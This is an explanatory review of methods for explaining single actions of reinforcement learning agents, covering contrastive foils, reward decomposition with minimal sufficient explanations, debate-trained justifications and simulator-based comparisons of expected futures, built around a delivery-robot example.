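# Contrastive and local explanations of reinforcement learning agents' actions

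## What does it mean to explain one action of a reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. Researchers have applied it to games, robots and other problems that require a long series of decisions. In many recent systems a neural network picks the actions, and people can't tell why it picked one by reading its weights. The field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to recover these reasons. Much of its work concerns single decisions, and the question is usually why the agent took one action rather than another.

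### What the agent computes

Suppose a delivery robot reaches a junction in an office building and turns left. A bystander asks why it did not turn right.

Textbooks describe the robot's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function (the probability of each next state, given the present state and action), a reward function that returns a number for each step, and a discount factor γ (above 0 and at most 1). "Markov" refers to the assumption that what comes next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the robot got there. A state is what the robot observes at one moment, usually a list of features such as the distance to the destination along each corridor, the number of people in each corridor and the battery charge. The robot's policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over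 actions.

Discounting multiplies a reward that arrives k steps from now by γᵏ, so later rewards count for less. If a delivery earns 10 points and γ is 0.9, a delivery four steps away is worth 10 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 6.56 points now, and one six steps away is worth 5.31.

The Q-value of an action puts all this into one number. It is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards:

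Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the action itself and r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards for the steps after it. An agent that has learned Q-values can act greedily, which means taking the action with the highest one. During training it usually does this only most of the time. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the common scheme, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε, so that it gets to try things it currently rates as poor. (If the robot turned left on one of those occasions, the honest explanation is that it rolled a die.)

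If the trained robot's Q-values are 6.56 for left and 5.31 for right, one answer for the bystander is that left has the higher Q-value. That answer is true but nearly useless, because it only puts a number on a preference the bystander had already seen.

The same two Q-values are also compatible with quite different reasons. Suppose that in one building both corridors are empty, and the left one leads to the destination in four steps and the right one in six, which gives the two values above. In a second building, the right corridor takes only two steps but is full of people. The robot has a one in ten chance of bumping into somebody at the next step, which would lose it 31 points, after which it carries on. Turning right is then worth 8.10 for the delivery minus 2.79 for the expected bump, or 5.31 again. The Q-values in the two buildings match to two decimals, but the robot turns left to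 avoid a detour in the first and accepts a detour to avoid people in the second. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) makes the general point that a person can compare two Q-values to see how much the agent prefers an action, but the numbers "give no insight" into the gains and losses behind the preference.

### Local or global, added or built in

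An explanation of this one turn is a local explanation because it covers one decision in one state. A global explanation covers the whole policy, for instance by showing how the robot tends to behave at crowded junctions.

Explanations also differ in when they are made. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) call a model intrinsically interpretable if its designers built it in an understandable form, such as a small decision tree. Post-hoc methods add an explanation to an agent that has already been trained. One way is to train a decision tree to imitate the agent's neural network and then read the tree. Milani and colleagues point out that this explains the tree and not the original policy. The tree is also trained only on the states in its examples, so it may go wrong in new ones.

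Post-hoc explanation also has a stricter limit. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) proves that an ordinarily trained agent's Q-function is not enough to recover the future states the agent expects. For example, the two buildings have different futures but equal Q-values, so no calculation from the Q-values alone can identify the right future. The paper's solution is to learn the expected futures alongside the Q-values during training, without changing what the agent learns to do. The explanation is then neither post-hoc in the usual sense nor a simpler kind of policy, and several of the more informative methods for explaining single actions also fall between these two categories.

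### Why this rather than that

The bystander supplied an alternative, turning right. Philosophers of explanation call the thing that happened the fact and the alternative the foil. Naming the foil changes which causes count as an answer. Lipton's *Making a Difference* gives the example of a famine in India. The drought may explain why there was a famine this year rather than in other years, but not why there was one in India rather than in other countries that had the same drought. The government's failure to stock food might explain that.

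Under Lipton's Difference Condition, an explanation of why P happened rather than Q must cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of Q's not happening. The requirement about corresponding events distinguishes this rule from the account Lipton was attacking. David Lewis had proposed that an explanation should cite a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil. Lewis's example was that he went to Monash University rather than to Oxford in 1979 because Monash invited him. If Oxford had invited him too, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test, since it could never have caused him to go to Oxford, but it would no longer explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. The Difference Condition rules it out because the Oxford invitation corresponds to it.

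In the second building, the robot turns left partly because it earns 10 points for delivery. But those points don't explain why it turns left rather than right, because it would earn the same 10 points at the end of the right corridor. The crowd can explain the difference because it is in only one corridor.

This theory fits a learning agent well, though imperfectly. Lipton admits that it works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare, such as two countries or two patients, and the robot never turned right. A Q-function reduces this difficulty because it contains an estimate for the action not taken in the same state. Lipton also leaves open how to explain a choice when several differences support opposite outcomes. This is normal for a reinforcement learning agent. Here, the shorter route is a reason to turn right and the crowd is a reason to turn left. The theory has no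 rule for weighing the two, but the robot's reward function provides one by measuring both in points.

Psychologists reached a similar view by studying how people answer each other. Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, argues that every why-question contains a "rather than", stated or implied, and that whatever the fact and the foil share becomes background. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought this idea to computer science in a review of more than 250 social science publications. The first of the four findings that Miller thought most AI researchers had missed is that explanations are contrastive. Miller argues that this is useful in practice because a foil shows which part of the system the questioner has failed to understand, and because an answer confined to the difference can leave out most of the causes. Miller also complains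 that most systems that accept a contrastive question give two complete explanations, one for each case, and leave the person to find the difference.

That argument is still influential. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) takes fact, foil and the Difference Condition as its starting point for reinforcement learning. But the evidence for the argument is mostly about people explaining everyday events to each other. It makes contrast a sensible design goal, but it doesn't show that contrastive explanations help people understand a trained agent better. Miller also reports that the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber reject the idea that every why-question has a hidden foil. They hold that some questions come from plain curiosity about how something came about, and that the right answer to these is the unbroken causal story.

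### The same turn, four foils

A short example from *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) shows how much hangs on the foil. "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" is a fine answer if the foil is drinking nothing, and no answer at all if the foil is drinking tea. The robot in the second building gives the same kind of result:

| "Why did the robot turn left …" | An answer that works | An answer that fails |
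| --- | --- | --- |
| … rather than right?" | The right corridor is crowded and the left one is not | Delivery earns 10 points |
| … rather than wait at the junction?" | Delay makes the delivery worth less | The right corridor is crowded |
| … when it turned right yesterday?" | The crowd was not there yesterday | The left corridor takes four steps, as it always has |
| … when the other robot turned right?" | The other robot's parcel was for a room on the right | Both robots lose points for bumping into people |

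The questions in the last two rows compare the decision with one made at another time or by another agent, and comparing Q-values within one state cannot answer them. Most methods for explaining single actions assume that the foil is a different action in the same state, as in the first two rows.

People often leave the foil out, so someone has to guess it. Reading "why left?" as "why left rather than anything else?" doesn't help because, as Miller relates from Lipton's work, answering that question amounts to listing all the causes. Using the second-best action as the default foil can also miss the intended question. In the second building, the second-best action is waiting, which adds one step of discounting and so has a Q-value of 0.9 × 6.56 = 5.90, above the 5.31 for turning right. A bystander who wanted to know why the agent didn't turn right would instead get an explanation of why it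 didn't wait.

### Three questions that sound alike

Even with the fact and the foil settled, "why left rather than right?" can be a request for different things.

The question may be which reasons favour left over right. In the second building, right scores 1.54 points more for arriving sooner but 2.79 points less for the likely bump, so left wins by 1.25. This answer gives one reason for left and one against, with the size of each, and both concern the actual state.

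The question may also ask what would have happened if the agent had turned right. The answer is a forecast, such as that the agent would have reached the door in two steps but gone through a crowd, with a 10% chance of hitting somebody. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Merhout and Inclezan, 2026) takes this approach with a program that plans hospital rotas from written rules and does not learn. When a user questions an assignment, the program constructs a scenario in which it acted differently and looks for undesirable events in it. A forecast need not explain how the agent weighs the outcomes, so a bystander could know everything about the crowd and still not know why a 10% risk outweighs saving two steps.

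The bystander may instead want to know what would have had to be different for the robot to turn right. The answer then describes another state, such as one where the crowd is thin enough that the chance of a bump is below about 5.5%, which would give right the higher Q-value. Right would also have the higher Q-value if the crowd stayed the same but a closed door lengthened the left route from four steps to seven. Many changes would flip the choice, and any single one may give a poor idea of the trade-off behind it.

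The terminology makes these easy to confuse, especially the word "counterfactual". Miller reserves it for the imagined absence of a cause and uses "foil" for the imagined other outcome. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) distinguishes contrastive explanations, which address why the fact occurred and the foil did not, from counterfactual ones, which address which past events would have brought about the foil. In reinforcement learning, however, papers that generate altered states commonly present them as answers to the contrastive question "why action a rather than action b?"

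### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what determines the agent's choice, and plausible to the degree that a person finds it convincing. It can have either quality without the other.

Some systems train a language model on reasons that people wrote for the actions they saw, so that it produces similar sentences. These can sound excellent because people wrote the originals, but nothing in the procedure ties them to the agent's own computation. Milani and colleagues warn that such rationalisations may raise trust without giving it any foundation. Miller, however, allows that a convincing explanation might sometimes serve better than the true cause when the aim is to win someone's trust. For anyone who wants to predict or debug the agent, the warning is more persuasive, since a convincing story about the wrong cause leads them to look for the fault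 in the wrong place.

An explanation can also be faithful but implausible, as with the game-playing agent that Anderson and colleagues trained. Its estimates included heavy expected penalties for damaging its own side, even for many actions that attacked enemies, although the trained agent appeared never to attack a friend unless it had no other choice. The researchers traced these penalties to the training algorithm, which had learned from the agent's exploratory moves as well as its sensible ones. A faithful explanation has to include the penalties, even though omitting them would be tidier, because they were part of the sum that determined the action.

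A faithful explanation describes what led the agent to act, even if the agent was wrong about the world. If the robot turned because it mistook a row of coat stands for a crowd, "it expected to bump into people" is a faithful explanation of the turn.

### Where action-level methods sit

Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorts more than 250 papers, none later than 2024, by whether they explain the whole policy, a sequence of interactions, or a single action. Sequences have had the least attention, with 13 papers. Saulières divides the action-level papers by the kind of information in their explanations. The 54 papers on feature importance identify the parts of the current state that led to the action. Of these, 32 use saliency maps (heat maps over an image), 15 use general-purpose tools that assign each input feature a share of the influence on the output,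 and only five construct a nearby state in which the agent would act differently. The 31 papers on expected outcomes justify the action by what should follow from it. Of these, 16 give future states, ten give rewards, five give whole sequences, and one gives the further actions that a choice makes possible. These groups overlap slightly.

The field has no agreed classification of explanations. Milani and colleagues group explanations by reward with methods that trace a decision back to the training data. Saulières's division is more useful to someone asking about a single action, but it does not match the three questions above. Reasons for and against an action can be features of the present state or future rewards, so they fall on both sides of the division. A heat map that marks the crowd as important does not show whether the crowd counted for or against going left, or which alternative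 left was compared with. The reward papers come closest to answering the bystander's question as asked, because eight of the ten split the total reward into named types, such as fuel cost and crash penalty, so that each action has its own list of gains and losses.

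## How are reasons for and against an action computed?

The idea of splitting a choice into reasons for and against predates deep reinforcement learning. *Arguing for Decisions* (Bonet and Geffner, 1996; online 2013) describes a program that settles simple everyday questions this way. The user lists positive goals (things to bring about) and negative goals (things to avoid), and ranks them by importance. A goal that an action would help bring about is a reason for the action if the goal is positive and a reason against it if negative. Roughly, a reason is strong if the action is likely to have the effect, weak if it might, and empty otherwise.

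The program compares two actions on the most important goal first, and moves down the ranking only if that goal favors neither. Suppose someone is deciding whether to approach an unfamiliar dog. Curiosity is a strong reason to approach, because doing so is sure to satisfy it. The risk of injury is only a weak reason against, because the dog may not be aggressive. The program still recommends keeping away, because avoiding injury ranks above satisfying curiosity. If the dog turns out to be a kind that is unlikely to bite, the program recommends approaching it.

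The ranking makes decisions easy to explain, but it cannot weigh a large amount of one thing against a small amount of another. Bonet and Geffner describe a fatal disease whose only treatment seldom works and always has unpleasant side effects. The program treats unlikely outcomes as impossible, so it considers death equally certain with or without the treatment. It therefore recommends doing nothing, to avoid the side effects, which Bonet and Geffner call unreasonable. They also show how their model relates to ordinary decision theory, in which (if utilities are additive) the value of an action is the sum over goals of each goal's utility times its probability. Later methods returned to this sum and kept its numerical values.

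*Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009) covers decision processes whose transition probabilities and rewards are already known, so a computer can calculate the best policy without trial and error. Its explanations are based on occupancy frequencies, which are the expected number of times the agent will be in each situation, with later visits counting for less. The value of the policy is the sum of each situation's occupancy frequency multiplied by its reward, so each product is part of the case for the recommended action.

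An explanation is sufficient, in their sense, if its terms alone prove that the recommended action is best. The method checks this by assuming the worst about everything it leaves out:

V = Σ (included terms) λᵢrᵢ + Σ (omitted terms) λᵢr_min

where λᵢ is an occupancy frequency, rᵢ the reward that goes with it, and r_min the lowest reward possible. If V is still above the Q-value of every other action, the included terms are sufficient. The minimal sufficient explanation uses as few terms as it can.

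Khan and colleagues tried this on a program that recommends elective courses, with probabilities taken from the records of 14,000 undergraduates at the University of Waterloo. One term was enough in 134 of the 182 starting states, and two were enough in the other 48. A second program prompts people with dementia while they wash their hands. Its explanations could draw on 19 terms but never needed more than six in 382 starting states. Explanations generally got longer as the second-best action came closer to the best.

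The program presents the terms to the user in fixed sentence templates, which lose some of the information. In one example, it recommended a pair of courses because they would take the student to six completed courses by the final term "about 0.86 times", which was "as high as any other action". The program uses that wording for anything from a tie to a frequency just short of twice the next highest, so the student can't tell how much better the recommended pair is. The explanation also compares the recommended action with all the alternatives at once. In a study with 37 students, participants repeatedly asked why one action was better than another, especially when they preferred a different one. Khan and colleagues responded by printing the same terms for both actions.

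### A Q-value for every reward type

A learning agent usually has no table of transition probabilities. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to get reasons from such an agent by changing what it learns. The method uses the fact that many reward functions are already sums. For example, the reward for an agent that plays the video game Dota 2 adds up more than ten quantities, such as kills, deaths and net worth, but a standard learning algorithm receives only the total.

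Reward decomposition gives the algorithm the parts as well. If C is the set of reward types, then

R(s, a) = Σ_c R_c(s, a)

and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each type. Q_c(s, a) is an ordinary Q-value that counts only rewards of type c. Because expectations and discounted sums both add up, so do the Q-values:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

The agent still chooses actions by their total. The Q_c values, which Juozapaitis and colleagues treat as a vector, only show how much each component contributes to that total.

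To explain why the agent prefers a₁ to a₂, they subtract one vector from the other:

Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

This is the reward difference explanation. A positive Δ_c is a reason for a₁ and a negative one is a reason for a₂. Anything the two actions have in common cancels out, as it should when explaining why one was chosen over the other.

Suppose that the delivery robot has five reward types, and that it has learned these values for turning left and right at a junction:

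| Reward type | Left | Right | Difference (left − right) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delivery | 10 | 6 | +4 |
| Collision | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| Comfort | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Energy | −6 | −1 | −5 |
| Time | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | +2 |

The robot turns left. Delivery, collision and comfort favour that choice, while energy and time oppose it.

Five differences are easy to read, but twenty would not be. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a shorter version, the minimal sufficient explanation, which has a supporting half and an opposing half. The supporting half begins with the total disadvantage of the chosen action:

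d = Σ |Δ_c| over all types with Δ_c < 0

For the robot, d = 5 + 1 = 6. The supporting set, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of reasons whose sum is greater than d:

MSX⁺ = the smallest M ⊆ C such that Σ_{c∈M} Δ_c > d

No single positive reason exceeds d = 6, but delivery and collision sum to 7, so MSX⁺ = {delivery, collision}. A computer can find this set by adding positive reasons from largest to smallest until the sum exceeds d.

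The opposing half is there to show why the supporting set needs all its members. It uses the just-insufficient advantage, which is what remains of the supporting set after its smallest reason goes:

v = Σ_{c∈MSX⁺} Δ_c − min_{c∈MSX⁺} Δ_c

Here v = 7 − 3 = 4. The opposing set is the smallest set of reasons against the action that outweighs v:

MSX⁻ = the smallest M ⊆ C such that Σ_{c∈M} −Δ_c > v

Energy alone counts 5 against turning left, so MSX⁻ = {energy}. In words, the robot turned left because that was better for delivery and for avoiding collisions, and it needed both reasons to make up for the extra energy. Comfort and time drop out. (If every difference favours the chosen action, the paper treats both sets as empty, though the strict inequality would still put the largest reason into MSX⁺.)

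Khan and colleagues' rule would usually give a longer explanation than Juozapaitis and colleagues' method, because it gives every omitted term its worst possible value and never shows the user any reasons against the action. Juozapaitis and colleagues use the agent's own estimates of the opposing reasons' values, because the agent's preference depends on those estimates.

The short version can be sensitive to small changes. If the left corridor were slower, with a time score of −2.5 instead of −1, left would still win by half a point. But d would be 7.5, and delivery and collision together would no longer exceed it. Comfort would have to be added, bringing their total to 8. Then v would be 7, and only energy and time together would exceed it. This change of 1.5 points in one minor type would expand the explanation from three reasons to all five, while the full list of differences would hardly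 change.

### Why the learning rule matters

All of this assumes that each Q_c is an accurate forecast for the policy the agent really follows. Whether it is depends on a detail of the training. In the simplest setting the agent keeps a table with one entry for each combination of state, action and reward type. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r_c and arriving in state s′, it updates the entry for each type:

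Q_c(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q_c(s, a) + α [r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a′)]

where α is the learning rate. The update needs some next action a′ to stand for what the agent will do from s′ onwards. Three algorithms differ only in how they pick it:

| Algorithm | Next action a′ in the update for type c | What Q_c comes to estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HRA | The action with the highest Q_c | Reward of type c if the agent cared only about type c from then on |
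| drSARSA | The action the agent takes next, exploration included | Reward of type c under the policy it followed while learning |
| drQ | The action with the highest total, Σ_c Q_c | Reward of type c under the policy it will follow once trained |

*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) introduced the hybrid reward architecture (HRA) to speed up learning, not to provide explanations. Each reward type usually depends on only a few features, so its value function is easier to learn than the one for the total reward. The paper's agent beat human players at the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man.

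Under the rule in the table, each reward type's values are calculated as if the agent will pursue only that type from the next step on. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017), from the same research group, analyses the problem this causes. Suppose an agent can take either of two rewards, each worth 1, or stay where it is, and that taking one ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, staying put has a value of 0.9 for each reward type, because the agent could take that type's reward at the next step. The sum is 1.8, which counts both rewards even though the agent can take only one. This is more than the 1 for taking either reward now, so the agent stays put for ever. With two equal rewards, this happens whenever γ is above 0.5, and most agents use a much higher γ.

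This doesn't contradict the Ms. Pac-Man result. Laroche and colleagues report that the Ms. Pac-Man agent used another rule, which averages over all the next actions, and *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes HRA the same way. Averaging removes the trap, but it is hardly a better basis for explanations, because the values then describe an agent that moves at random after its first action.

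drSARSA has a milder fault. Its values are consistent with each other and they converge, but they describe the agent as it was during training, when it sometimes took random actions. A robot that will never again swerve at random can still have a collision value that includes the cost of random swerves. The game-playing agent that Anderson and colleagues trained, with its heavy penalties for harming its own side, had the same problem. Reducing the exploration isn't a remedy, because an explanation also needs good estimates for the action the agent didn't choose, and the agent only gets those by trying it.

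drQ, short for decomposed reward Q-learning, first finds the action with the best total and then uses that action in the update for every type. Juozapaitis and colleagues took the rule from earlier work on teams of agents, where nobody had settled whether it converges. They proved that it does. If the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often and the learning rate shrinks at the standard pace (the rates sum to infinity but their squares don't), then with probability 1 every Q_c(s, a) converges to its true value under the optimal policy.

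The standard convergence proof for Q-learning covers the total value but not its components, whose convergence matters more for explanations. The proof requires each update to be a contraction, meaning that it brings any two sets of estimates closer together, and early drQ updates don't seem to be contractions. The paper shows that the updates become contractions after a finite number of steps. Laroche and colleagues had already proposed a very similar rule in 2017 and argued that it reaches the overall optimum if every component has access to the full state.

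The theorem holds only when the agent's values are stored in a table. Most agents of practical interest use neural networks instead. For these, Juozapaitis and colleagues offer a version called drDQN, which has no such guarantee, so its accuracy has to be measured case by case.

### What the separate values brought to light

Juozapaitis and colleagues measured the accuracy of the separate Q-values in CliffWorld, a grid small enough for them to calculate the correct values exactly. The agent loses 10 points for falling off a cliff, gains 10 for a gold bar, and gains 1 or 15 for the two treasure chests. It loses 20 points for meeting the monster according to the paper's text, but only 2 according to the map's caption. The episode ends when the agent reaches a cliff, the monster or a treasure. Over five training runs, the network versions of drQ and drSARSA both learned the best route and almost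 exactly correct separate Q-values, while HRA learned neither.

HRA's agent reached the cell directly below the large treasure, moved right into a wall, and stayed there until the episode ran out. Its total Q-values would only have shown that it preferred this action, but the separate Q-values for gold and treasure showed why. For every action that didn't end the episode, HRA's estimates included rewards for both the gold and the treasure. The gold estimate assumed the agent would go back to the cliffs for a gold bar, while the treasure estimate assumed it would step up to the chest. Stepping up would have ended the episode before the agent could get any gold, so it kept putting that off and got neither reward. The same problem occurs in Laroche and colleagues' example.

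The second test was Lunar Lander, a standard simulation in which the agent fires its main, left or right engine, or none. The researchers split its reward into eight types. Four come from the task: a landing bonus and penalties for crashing, using main-engine fuel and using side-engine fuel. The other four are shaping rewards, which designers add to help the agent learn faster. They concern the craft's angle, leg contact with the ground, speed, and distance from the landing pad.

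The agents trained with drDQN and with the network version of drSARSA landed safely, but their explanations surprised the researchers by showing that the shaping rewards governed almost every decision. Even close to the pad, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most, the minimal sufficient explanation for firing the main engine consisted of speed and distance. A designer would want to know this, since shaping rewards are only a means to the real goal.

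HRA's agent never learned to land. In one state it preferred to do nothing and crash, and the differences showed that this saved fuel and avoided the penalties for speed and instability. The separate values also exposed a training fault that the total would probably have hidden. Some reward types that can only be negative, such as the speed penalty, had large positive Q-values under HRA. The researchers traced this to Adam, a common optimisation method, which had produced small positive errors early in training that later updates amplified.

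These are good examples of debugging, but the people reading the explanations were the experts who had invented them. It takes studies with users to find out whether anyone else benefits. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to actor-critic algorithms, in which one network picks the actions and another estimates their value, and used it to find faults while designing agents. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (2024) applied it to several agents working together, and *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026) includes drQ among several methods for explaining learning agents in wireless networks.

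### Who chooses the reward types?

The designer has to choose the types, and the choice affects the reasons. If the robot's designer had subtracted energy use from delivery to make one type, "net earnings", left would score 10 − 6 = 4 on it and right 6 − 1 = 5, a difference of −1. Collision, comfort and time would still differ by +3, +1 and −1. The disadvantages would then total only 2, and the advantage in collision would be enough to outweigh them. The explanation would become that the robot turned left to avoid collisions, and delivery, previously the largest reason for turning left, would be part of a small reason against it. The agent's behaviour and total Q-values would be unchanged, and the arithmetic of both explanations is correct.

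The number of types also affects the result, because the minimal sufficient explanation is the one with the fewest reasons. If the designer had divided delivery into four types worth +1 each, the supporting set would have needed five members instead of two to exceed 6.

The convergence theorem applies to any split that adds up to the total reward, so it can't rule out useless ones. *RD2* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2020) lists some examples. One can split a reward r into r/2 and r/2, or into r and 0. One can also pick any function f of the agent's position and split r into r + f and −f. With a large enough f, an explanation could show a big invented reason for an action and an equally big invented reason against it.

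One method learns how to split the total reward into parts, using the features that each part depends on. Under this method, a good split is one in which each part depends on as little information as possible and no part's features are all contained in another's. The algorithm trains a mask over the features for each part of the reward. It penalises masks that let through more information than necessary and masks that resemble each other, and it requires the predicted parts to add up to the reward the agent received.

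In a small test world, the agent earned 2 points for finding treasure and lost 2 for touching a monster. If both happened at once, the total was 0, the same as when nothing happened. The algorithm was given only the totals, but learned to tell these cases apart. It predicted 1.92 for treasure and −1.84 for the monster when both occurred, and 0.11 and −0.15 when neither did. It split rewards less accurately on Atari games. In Gopher, where catching the gopher earns 0.8 and filling a hole earns 0.15, the part that specialised in gophers predicted 0.61 and 0.59 in two examples of a catch. Most of the remainder went to the part for holes, whose prediction should have been near zero.

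Lin and colleagues developed their method to speed up learning, and it did. When the method is used for explanations, someone still has to decide how many parts to look for and work out what each one means.

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built on the same idea in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, but used it to explain actions. They object that ordinary reward decomposition shows which reward type favours an action but not what in the state makes it do so. For each part of the reward, their masks have to let through enough information to predict that part and as little else as possible, and the information has to differ between parts. When they learned the parts from the total reward, they too had to check by hand afterwards which part was which.

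To test the masks, Lu and colleagues compared the action the agent chose from the full state with the one it chose from the masked state. In Gopher, the two actions matched 84.6% of the time, against 79.9% for a version without the pressure towards small and distinct masks. In Ms. Pac-Man, they matched only 65.8% of the time with the full method, against 88.2% with the simpler version. So in about a third of decisions, the full method's explanation left out something that changed the choice. Lu and colleagues say that their method has difficulty when rewards depend on each other, as they do in Ms. Pac-Man, where eating an energy pill makes the ghosts edible. The delivery robot could easily have the same problem, since a collision also delays the delivery.

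A newer approach uses a language model to split the reward. *TalkToAgent* (2025) gives the model the reward function's code and a short description of the system, and asks for a version that returns the parts separately, with a concise name for each. This supplies the names that the learned splits lack. However, it needs a reward function written as readable code, and a sensible name doesn't prove that the split is good. A program can check that the parts add up to the full reward, but the useless splits that Lin and colleagues describe would also pass that check.

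### Evidence from trained debaters

Reasons for and against an action can also come from outside the agent. In *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, Sukovic and Radanovic (2024) trained neural networks to argue over how to treat patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The data came from the hospital records of 18,585 patients. Each state consists of 44 features, such as heart rate and white blood cell count, and each action is one of 25 combinations of doses of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure.

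Two neural networks, called debaters, each defend one of two competing treatments for a patient. They take turns revealing one feature of the patient's state, up to six in total. A judge, also a neural network, receives only the revealed values and scores how well they justify each treatment. The game is zero-sum, so each debater learns to pick features that support its own treatment and that its opponent can't easily undermine by revealing others.

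Sukovic and Radanovic trained the judge on artificial preferences, which assumed that the treatment a clinician had actually given was always better justified than one drawn at random. With six randomly chosen features, the judge picked the clinician's treatment 65% of the time. When a trained debater chose the six features to support that treatment, this rose to nearly 90%. The debater was arguing for the right answer, so any skill at persuasion would have raised the score, which makes the gain less impressive.

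A harder test used an opponent trained to persuade the judge to choose the wrong treatment. Each side revealed three features. Against this opponent, the judge's accuracy fell to 38%, which is worse than guessing, when the evidence for the right treatment came from a network trained without an opponent. Accuracy stayed at about 85% with debaters that had trained against one. This is good evidence that arguing against an opponent teaches a network to choose facts that remain convincing after other facts are revealed.

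Sukovic and Radanovic also compared the debaters with SHAP, a widely used tool that gives each input feature a share of the credit for an output. The judge reached only about 70% with the six features that SHAP ranked highest. But the comparison favours the debaters because they, unlike SHAP, were trained to persuade this particular judge.

Unlike reward decomposition, debate doesn't need a list of reward types, and its reasons are facts about the patient that a doctor can check. Its weakness is faithfulness, because a debater learns which facts will persuade the judge, and nothing in its training ties those facts to the calculation used to choose the treatment. The judge was also not a person. *Argumentation and Machine Learning* (Rago, Čyras and colleagues, 2024) calls the lack of user studies a crucial gap in research that combines argument with machine learning.

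Sukovic and Radanovic also used the debates to train the treatment policy itself. They mixed the ordinary medical reward with a bonus for choosing treatments that win debates. This makes the agent's decisions easier to defend, partly because it changes which treatments the agent chooses. Even with a quarter of the weight on debate, the new policy chose the same treatment as the original in only about 49% of cases, and with all the weight on debate, it did so in 35%.

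## How can the futures expected from two actions be compared?

Splitting a Q-value by reward type can show that the delivery robot's expected collision penalty is 3 points higher for turning right than for turning left. It doesn't show what the robot would do after the turn, or when any collisions would happen. The bystander needs a forecast for each action to learn either.

The simplest forecast is a single number. Saulières describes a method by Cruz, Dazeley and Vamplew that gives the probability that an action will lead to success. In the building with the crowded corridor, the robot could answer that it will always deliver without a bump if it turns left, but only nine times in ten if it turns right. Other methods describe the two futures in more detail and differ mainly in where the description comes from.

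### Running both futures in a simulator

One way to compare the futures of two actions is to run both in a simulator. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) does this with a program called COViz. At each state of a run, COViz forces the agent to take its second-best action, then lets it follow its own policy and records the next k states. It then restores the simulator to the original state and continues with the action the agent prefers. In the experiments, the agent drives a car on a motorway and k is 7. The viewer sees the car's actual path and a red rectangle that splits off from it to show where the other action would have led.

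COViz needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state, but it doesn't require retraining the agent. If k is too small, the paths have too few steps to separate, and if it is too large, the comparison increasingly reflects later decisions. Amitai and colleagues say that their method doesn't explicitly answer the "why" question. The viewer sees two outcomes and has to infer why the agent prefers one.

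*Know your Trajectory* (2025) applies a similar procedure to every step of a path, forbidding the action the agent took and forcing a different one. In its example, every alternative path was longer than the original. The forced action may not be the only reason, because the agent's own policy chooses every action after it. If the agent seldom visited those states in training, it may act badly there and make the alternative look worse than it would under a better policy. The comparison is still consistent with the agent's Q-values, which also estimate the return when the agent follows its own policy afterwards, but it can't show that the other action would be a bad choice for a more competent agent.

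### One action, a policy or a fixed path

Forcing a single action often fails to produce the future that the questioner had in mind. If the simulator makes the robot take one step to the right, the robot may turn round and go left after all. The forecast would then be the same delivery, slightly later. *TalkToAgent* therefore separates questions about a different action at one moment from questions about a different control strategy. A user can also draw a complete route, which makes three possible foils:

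| Foil | What the simulator runs | A question it suits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An action | One step to the right, then the robot's own policy | "Why not turn right here?" |
| A policy | A rule that keeps responding to the state | "Why not keep right until you reach a wall?" |
| A fixed path | The drawn steps, whatever the robot observes on the way | "Why not take this route?" |

van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, turn the user's question into a policy. They add a second value function to the one that the agent learned:

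Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a)

Q_t contains the agent's learned values, and Q_I gives extra value to the actions in the question. An agent that acts on the sum, Q_f, tries to do what the user suggested, but can still depart from it when something else is worth much more. To train Q_I, the method hands out a bonus in simulation whenever the agent takes the suggested action a_f instead of its usual action a_t:

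R_I(s, a_f) = (λ_f / λ) · w(s) · [R(s, a_f) − R(s, a_t)] · (1 + ε)

Here λ is the agent's discount factor, λ_f is the foil's, and ε is a small positive number meant to favour the suggested action. The weight w(s) = exp(−(d/σ)²) shrinks with the distance d from the state where the user asked the question. The foil policy therefore follows the suggestion near that state and gradually returns to the agent's policy farther away, at a rate set by σ.

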